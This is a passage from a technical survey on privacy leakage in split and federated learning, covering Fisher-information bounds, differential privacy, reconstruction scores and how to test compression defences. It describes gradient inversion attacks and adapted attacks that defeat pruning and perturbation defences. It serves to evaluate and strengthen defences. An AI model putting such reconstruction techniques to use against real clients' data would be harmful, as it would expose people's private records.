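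which is 23% at ε = 1, 69% at ε = 3 and 94% at ε = 5. A useful prediction therefore needs an ε at which the guarantee is already weak.

A less demanding goal is to show that no attacker can reconstruct the input accurately. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, do this with Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of the messages shifts when the input changes slightly. The client runs its layers $f$, which must be smooth, and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the $d$ input values, the leakage per value is

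$$\mathrm{dFIL}(x) = \frac{1}{d\,\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(J^\top J\right).$$

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, from 2022, had shown that an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL. The 2023 bound covers every attacker:

$$\mathrm{MSE} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{dFIL}(x)] + P} ,$$

where $P$ measures how much the attacker knew about the inputs beforehand.

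Suppose the input is one pixel whose brightness follows a bell curve with variance 0.06, and the client doubles it and adds noise of variance 0.25. Then dFIL is 4/0.25 = 16 and $P$ is 1/0.06, about 17. The attacker's error is at least 1/(16 + 17), or about 0.03. This lower bound is about half the error the attacker would have without the message.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two privacy levels, compared with 92.7% for the undefended network. The tuned version trains with the noise in place, adds a compression layer on the client, and rewards activations that need less noise.

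| Where the network is cut | 1/dFIL = 10, noise only | 1/dFIL = 10, tuned | 1/dFIL = 100, noise only | 1/dFIL = 100, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 10.7% | 74.4% | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| After block 4 | 22.1% | 91.4% | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| After block 6 | 78.5% | 92.4% | 33.5% | 87.6% |

In the 2022 tests, an attacker could not reconstruct anything recognisable at 1/dFIL = 10. Much of the gain in accuracy came from compression, since a shorter message needs less noise to hide the same input. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* reports that at a weaker privacy level, 1/dFIL = 1, the compression layer alone raised accuracy from 58.8% to 91.4% when the network was split after block 4. Splitting after the first convolution, as Pham and colleagues do with their binary client, still substantially reduced accuracy.

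Without noise, this bound is zero, so by this measure every deterministic network is completely invertible. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) improves on this by treating each direction of the input separately. Suppose there are two pixels and the client's message contains only the first, with a Fisher information of 100 for that pixel and 0 for the other. The attacker's prior knowledge adds 16 for each pixel. The 2023 bound pools the two pixels and gives 2/(100 + 32) = 0.015. The 2026 bound averages their errors and gives ½(1/116 + 1/16) = 0.036. As the noise shrinks to nothing, the 2023 bound falls to zero, but the 2026 bound stays at 0.031 because the message doesn't contain the second pixel.

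The noise-free bound suits clients that always discard the same directions of the input, as a linear projection does. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack beat it. The best possible attack matched the bound exactly for Gaussian inputs and linear encoders, but the bound was often loose for deeper, trained networks.

The 2023 bound doesn't apply to binarised activations, because its proof needs the message to change smoothly with the input and signs jump at zero. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere else, so anyone who applied the formula to signs anyway would wrongly conclude that they reveal nothing. The client can add noise to the activations before taking signs. The bound then holds for the noisy activations, and the signs can't reveal more than those do.

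The Fisher bounds are averages over the whole dataset, so an unusual input may leak more than they suggest. Both bounds also need an estimate of how much an attacker knows beforehand. Maeng and colleagues found that their bound failed in one CIFAR-10 test, probably because this estimate was poor. Hwang and colleagues use a trained image generator to get a better estimate. A bound on pixel error also doesn't prevent the server from inferring someone's gender or diagnosis.

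### What differential privacy implies about reconstruction

A small ε rules out reliable reconstruction of records that are hard to guess. If δ = 0, an attacker who could guess a record exactly with probability $q$ before seeing the message can do so with probability at most $e^\varepsilon q$ afterwards. If $q$ is one in a million, this bound is just under three in a million at ε = 1 and about 0.3% at ε = 8. At ε = 14 it exceeds 1, so it no longer rules out certain reconstruction.

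Photographs are much harder to guess, so even a very weak guarantee can prevent exact reconstruction. At ε = 100, the message can multiply the attacker's chances of guessing the image by up to about $2^{144}$, which is tiny compared with the $2^{9{,}000}$ or so plausible CIFAR-10 images. The same guarantee would allow the server to learn with near certainty whether the picture shows a cat. A large ε therefore leaves attributes unprotected, though it doesn't prove that an attacker can reconstruct the input.

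The guarantee also covers only information released through the step that adds noise. A differentially private optimiser limits what the client's weights reveal about a training record, but the client still computes its activations from the private input without noise. This is how Gawron and Stubbings' hijacking attack could succeed against clients that used such an optimiser.

Two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can also differ in how well they resist reconstruction. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) compared Gaussian noise with a mechanism that randomly rotates the gradient without changing its length. They set both to the same Rényi guarantee and attacked them with Geiping and colleagues' cosine search. Random rotation protected better against the attack, but Gaussian noise gave more accurate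 models.

One proposal is to judge mechanisms by Bayes' capacity instead of ε and δ. Bayes' capacity is the largest factor by which a message can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. For a plain sign this is 2, since a 50% guess becomes a certainty. For randomised response with $p = 0.5$ it is 1.5, since the guess is then right 75% of the time. In the proposal's experiments, Bayes' capacity tracked the success of a reconstruction attack better than ε and δ did.

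## How should a compression defence be tested?

Most compressed messages have no proof of privacy, so the case for using them depends on attacks having failed. A failed attack is evidence of privacy only if it would have succeeded without the compression and the score would have shown that success, and many tests check neither condition.

### Scores that disagree about the same picture

In Pham and colleagues' hijacking test, the mean squared error (MSE) stayed at 0.7 while a classifier's success at reading the reconstructed digits fell from 71% to 10%.

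*SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) reports similarly conflicting scores for ImageNet photographs reconstructed from the gradients of a vision transformer, a network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. The MSE was 0.082 without any defence, about the same as for a blank grey rectangle, and 0.080 with Gaussian noise on the gradients. By this measure the attack failed both times. But LPIPS, the perceptual distance, was 0.35 without noise and 0.66 with it, so the attack had recovered a good deal from the undefended gradients.

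The MSE also has no upper limit unless the attacker keeps pixels within their valid range. In *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023), Wang, Hugh and Li called it the most inconsistent of their measures. In one of their tests, two defences had MSEs of 13 and 21 billion but LPIPS scores of 0.70 and 0.71. The attacker's search had pushed some pixels far outside their valid range, so these errors don't measure privacy.

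MSE and PSNR are equivalent for a single image, but their averages over several images can rank defences in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker reconstructs two pictures from each of two clients, with MSEs of 0.00001 and 0.01 for the first client and 0.001 for both of the second client's pictures. The first client looks safer by average MSE (0.005 against 0.001) but less safe by average PSNR (35 dB against 30 dB), and the attacker has recovered one of its pictures almost exactly. Luo and colleagues report such a conflict on handwritten characters, where one defence raised the average MSE from 0.0003 to 0.0017, which suggests protection, but also raised the average PSNR from 36.9 to 40.8 dB, which suggests less protection.

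The tag comparison by Yue and colleagues scores what an image reveals instead of how close its pixels are. Their tagger knows 9,600 labels for objects, colours, seasons and so on, and they discard generic ones such as "Photograph". If $A$ and $B$ are the tags of the original and the reconstruction, the score is their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If the original is tagged dog, grass and night, and the reconstruction is tagged dog, grass and snow, they share two of the four distinct tags, so the score is 0.5.

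The table compares the output of their gradient attack with the generator's matching picture.

| Photograph | Reconstruction | PSNR | SSIM | Tag similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Gradient attack | 20.8 dB | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Robin | Generated match | 15.3 dB | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | Gradient attack | 21.3 dB | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Butterfly | Generated match | 13.9 dB | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The gradient attack's own output matches the original far better than the generator's picture does when the two are scored by pixels. Its robin does poorly when scored by tags, coming no closer to the original than a generated bird does to a random photograph of the same species, which scores about 0.25. The generator worked only from the attack's output and the label, so its picture cannot contain more information about the private image than they do. The tag score probably rose because a tagger reads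 a clean picture more easily than a smeared one. A low tag score on a blurry reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The measure's tags also leave out actions, orientation and body size, and all tags count equally. The tagger can make mistakes, and once tagged a shoe in a picture of a dog. Yue and colleagues offer the measure as a supplement to the usual scores.

Generators also cause the opposite problem, because they can produce a convincing picture from the label alone. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the generator attack of Li, Zhang and colleagues on six different photographs of birds. The attack returned six clear pictures of birds that resembled one another but not the originals. Testers can detect this by placing the original among 99 other pictures of its class and checking whether the reconstruction is closest to the original. An attack that has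 learned only the label will succeed about 1% of the time.

People can also judge reconstructions directly. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three volunteers whether reconstructions of stained tissue samples showed the same things as the originals. The volunteers said yes for 20.4% of images from the paper's own attack (SSIM 0.68) and 0.35% from the generator-based attack of Yue and colleagues (SSIM 0.55). SSIM alone would make the second attack look half-successful, although the volunteers recognised almost none of its reconstructions.

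### When the search gets stuck

Like the sign function, rounding is flat almost everywhere. The 2-bit quantiser from earlier sends 0.17 for any value between 0 and 0.34, so a small change to the attacker's guess usually doesn't change the output. A search that follows the slope can therefore stall even though the message still contains plenty of information about the input.

The zero and missing gradients that Liu and Zhu found on 8-bit classifiers in 2026 come from post-training quantisation, which rounds a model after training.

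A model quantised to 8 bits is not necessarily immune to attack, even if its gradients are useless to the attacker. Liu and Zhu switched to attacks that use only the model's predictions. One of these succeeded 26% of the time against a 4-bit ResNet-50, compared with 54% at full precision, while quantisation reduced the model's accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6%. They counted a success only if both the target model and an independent classifier recognised the intended person. Quantisation therefore helped, but much less than the useless gradients would suggest.

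These attacks recover a typical picture of a person from a deployed model and don't invert messages sent during training. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about collaborative training, and only the stalled gradient is relevant there.

An attack's search can also get stuck when it has the exact gradients. Fan and colleagues showed this on a small network with single images. An early attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. When they added visible noise to the true images, as much as 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, the distance stayed below 0.1. The attack had therefore ended further from the target gradient than a badly degraded copy of the right answer. Its reconstructions were noisy because the search failed, not because many different images have nearly the same gradient, which is a common explanation.

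The same comparison is useful for compressed gradients. A researcher can compute the mismatch that the attacker's objective gives for the private image. If the search ends with a higher mismatch than this, the search failed. If it ends with an equal or lower mismatch on a quite different image, the objective cannot identify the private image, either because the compressor removed the difference between the two or because the objective does not account for the compression.

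Fan and colleagues also worked out why the search struggles. Let $x$ be the private image, $x'_j$ the guess after $j$ steps, $\eta$ the step size and $\nabla D$ the slope of the mismatch at the guess. Then

$$\|x'_{j+1}-x\|^2=\|x'_j-x\|^2-2\eta\,\langle x'_j-x,\nabla D\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla D\|^2 .$$

If the inner product of the slope $\nabla D$ and $x'_j-x$ is at least $\mu\|x'_j-x\|^2$, and $\|\nabla D\|^2$ is at most $L\|x'_j-x\|^2$, then a step moves the guess $x'_j$ closer to the private image $x$ whenever the step size $\eta$ is below $2\mu/L$. For the early attack, this limit was found to be tiny and to keep changing, so almost any fixed step size would overshoot.

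Their own attack, FedLeak, compares only the half of the gradient entries that are largest in the guess's gradient. It also blends the slope at the guess with the slope a little further along, which damps steps that would overshoot. On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, it reached 23.1 dB, while three earlier attacks reached between 9.9 and 11.3 dB from the same kind of undefended gradients.

FedLeak's first change suggests that pruning by size is a weak defence, because it removes the small gradient entries, which this attack does better without. An attacker who saw only the largest 20% of entries did about as well as one who saw the full gradient, while an attacker who saw only the smallest 20% recovered very little.

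### How realistic should the client be?

Wang and colleagues argued in 2023 that gradient attacks pose little threat to real deployments. Clients in production take many training steps before uploading anything. For example, a client with 500 images takes about 78 steps if it makes five passes over the data in batches of 32. Momentum and changing step sizes make the resulting update harder to simulate.

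They also found that the published attack code started the network from weights spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The PyTorch library's default range is much narrower, about ±0.036 for a layer with 768 inputs. In their test on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction was very noisy with the default weights and almost unrecognisable with a trained network.

Even with the wide weights, small changes to the training setup weakened the cosine attack. It reproduced a single handwritten character exactly, but SSIM fell to 0.70 when the client trained on two characters in two separate steps. It recovered one picture from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures.

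Two years later, Fan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed federated-learning studies and industrial software and found that batches typically held 16 to 64 examples, and that clients mostly took either one step or one pass over their data before uploading. They attacked a pretrained 10-layer ResNet at the start of training and every 2,000 rounds up to round 10,000. From batches of 64, they recovered ImageNet photographs at 19.0 dB and pictures of skin lesions at 22.2 dB, without auxiliary data.

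The disagreement is partly about the attacks. Wang and colleagues used two older ones. Fan and colleagues' result is good evidence that trained weights and batches of 64 don't protect clients by themselves.

The two papers largely agree on the effect of local steps. With tissue images and batches of 16, FedLeak's PSNR fell from 18.4 dB after one local step to 15.6 dB after four and 13.6 dB after twelve. Fan and colleagues call 13.6 dB a medium risk, where the attacker recovers the content of only a small share of the images. Their clients used a small step size of 0.0001. A model that barely changes during local training produces an update close to a single large-batch gradient, so clients with larger step sizes are probably harder to attack than the ones tested.

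The right setting for testing a compression defence depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a compressor removes, it is best to use gradients of single images from a newly initialised network, because the attack works on them when they are uncompressed. To find out how much the client risks, the test should use the client's real setting. Researchers go wrong when they test compression only in the real setting and credit it with the result, since the attack might have failed there without compression.

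Suppose an attack gets 25 dB from single images and 10 dB from batches of 64, and also gets 10 dB from those batches when clients send only gradient signs. This is no evidence that sending signs protects the images, because the attack already fails at that batch size when full gradients are sent. Yue and colleagues plotted defences by accuracy and by how badly the cosine attack did against them, and ordinary federated averaging with no defence landed among the ideal defences.

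Batches also protect clients unevenly. A defence that works only when batches are large and varied fails clients who have few records or whose records are all alike. Luo and colleagues found batches dominated by a few classes easier to invert. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern, with reconstructions reaching 18.8 dB for clients holding one class of tissue and 17.7 dB for clients holding five.

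Compression and batch size can reinforce each other as defences, because a larger batch leaves fewer bits of a one-bit gradient for each image. If this effect is real, compressed gradients will leak less than uncompressed gradients at the same batch size.

Secure aggregation enlarges the effective batch without changing the client's training. In Fan and colleagues' test, FedLeak did much worse with two clients per round and failed with three, when the sum covered 576 images. But the cryptography took each client 702 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 seconds for training.

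### Compression in recent defence papers

Papers that propose a new defence usually compare it with older ones, so they provide new evidence about compression. Much of this evidence is about pruning, and little is about quantisation.

In *CENSOR*, each client draws 20 random vectors perpendicular to its true gradient and sends the one that lowers the loss most. Zhang and colleagues compared this defence with noise, clipping, sparsification and Soteria, which prunes a single layer, but not with a quantiser. They attacked ten images per dataset, one at a time, in the first round, and reported the best of four attempts.

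On CIFAR-10, two of the five attacks did better on sparsified gradients than on raw ones, improving from 30.4 to 35.7 dB and from 17.2 to 23.8 dB. A sparsified gradient cannot contain more information than the raw one, so the differences come from searches that don't always converge, and ten images are too few to average out this variation.

Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker averaged over many random draws of the defence, which changed almost nothing. They ran it only against their own method, *CENSOR*. Luo and colleagues found an easier attack. *CENSOR* perturbs gradients only during the first few epochs, because leaving it on reduces accuracy too much, so the attacker can wait until the perturbation stops. This raised the PSNR of reconstructed handwritten digits from 8.2 to 16.4 dB. The published algorithm can also send the raw gradient, because the client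 starts with it as the best candidate and replaces it only if one of 20 perpendicular gradients lowers the loss.

Luo and colleagues' recent tests of older defences clearly show what adapting an attack can do. The researchers ran the cosine attack on handwritten digits, first unchanged and then with one modification for each defence. For pruning, the attacker prunes the gradient of its guess in the same way that the client prunes its own gradient.

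| Defence | PSNR, standard attack | PSNR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 90% of entries pruned | 12.9 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Smallest 75% and largest 5% pruned | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB |
| Soteria, 80% of one layer pruned | 10.8 dB | 38.7 dB |

A 23 dB rise means the error is about 200 times smaller. 90% pruning would have looked like a strong defence if it had been tested against only the standard attack.

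Their own defence splits each layer's gradient matrix into components by singular value decomposition and sends only the strongest, which changes every entry and leaves no zeros to mark what was removed. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack had an error of 0.062, no better than guessing the average colour (0.06). An inverting network like that of Wu and colleagues had an error of 0.047, so the message still reveals some information about the image.

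The inverting network was more effective against pFGD, a compression defence that transforms the gradient into frequencies and drops some of them. Its error was 0.020, compared with 0.058 for the standard attack, a figure that makes pFGD look as good as sending nothing.

Luo and colleagues think this attacker is unrealistic because it needs data from the same distribution as the client's, but that objection is weak for everyday photographs. An attacker could also truncate the gradient of its own guess, as the pruning attacker does, because the server receives everything needed to imitate the truncation. Luo and colleagues mention the mixed-precision scheme of Ovi and colleagues when they survey earlier work, but none of the eight defences they compare against is a quantiser.

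Fan and colleagues tested quantisation, from 32 bits down to one, on tissue images. With one local step, it was the only defence that pushed FedLeak's reconstructions below 10 dB, but accuracy was then 10%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among the five equally common classes. Nobody would deploy that quantiser, and better one-bit methods train well, as Karimireddy and colleagues showed with error feedback. Fan and colleagues also didn't adapt the attack to quantisation. FedLeak still compares the uncompressed gradient of its guess with the quantised gradient the client sends.

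Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to replace such case-by-case testing with a general criterion. They treat pruning, noise and Soteria as functions $C$ that turn the true gradient $g$ into the one the client sends. If small changes in the input cannot change the gradient by more than a factor $l_g$, then any input whose true gradient equals the sent one is at least

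$$\frac{1}{l_g}\,\min\|C(g)-g\|$$

away from the private input. So the more a defence changes the gradient, the safer it looks.

A formula that measures protection by the compression error $\|C(g)-g\|$ holds only for an attacker who treats the message as the true gradient. Suppose the client doubles its gradient before sending it. The error then equals $\|g\|$, so the formula gives substantial protection, but an attacker who knows about the doubling can halve the message and recover the gradient exactly. A criterion for compression has to measure how many inputs are consistent with the message once the attacker knows the compressor.

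Testing a defence includes checking that it does what its description claims. Ren and Zhang report that an earlier defence based on perpendicular gradients produced gradients that were not perpendicular to the true ones, and that training could fail once they had corrected this.

### A test procedure

A sound test of a compressor would go roughly as follows.

1. Name the secret and the score. The secret might be a legible word, a face that an independent classifier matches to the right person, or a diagnosis. Report the attacker's success next to the best guess without the message, such as the average colour for pictures or the commonest class for an attribute.
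2. Attack the uncompressed messages first, with the same network, weights, batch size and number of local steps. If the attack fails here, the setting cannot show anything about compression. Start with single records and then move to the client's real setting.
3. Give the attacker the compressor. The search should compress its guess in the same way before comparing, use a smooth substitute for the slope of any rounding, treat hidden scales as unknowns to solve for, and average over random rounding. Afterwards, compare its final mismatch with that of the private data.
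4. Train an inverter on compressed messages, with auxiliary data of varying amount and similarity. In split learning this is a decoder for the compressed activations.
5. Compare defences at equal size and at equal accuracy, with each one tuned as a competent engineer would tune it. In the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, each entry that survives pruning takes 53 bits with its position. A fair opponent for one-bit signs therefore keeps only 1 entry in 53, which is 98% pruning and not the 90% that papers often test.
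6. Report the worst cases along with the average, over enough records to catch them. If an attack recovers none of 10 images, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 128 images the figure is 2.3%.
7. Attack several rounds together.

The last step needs the most explanation, because most tests look at one message at a time. If a client uses the same record $x$ in rounds 1 to $T$, the server can search for the input that fits all the messages $m_t$ at once:

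$$\min_{x}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(m_t,\;\mathcal C\big(\nabla_W\,\ell(x,W_t)\big)\Big),$$

where $W_t$ are the weights in round $t$ and $D$ is the mismatch. Each round gives a different view of the record, because the weights have changed. If the accuracy figures depend on error feedback, the test should include it, and the attacker's simulated client should keep a residual of its own.
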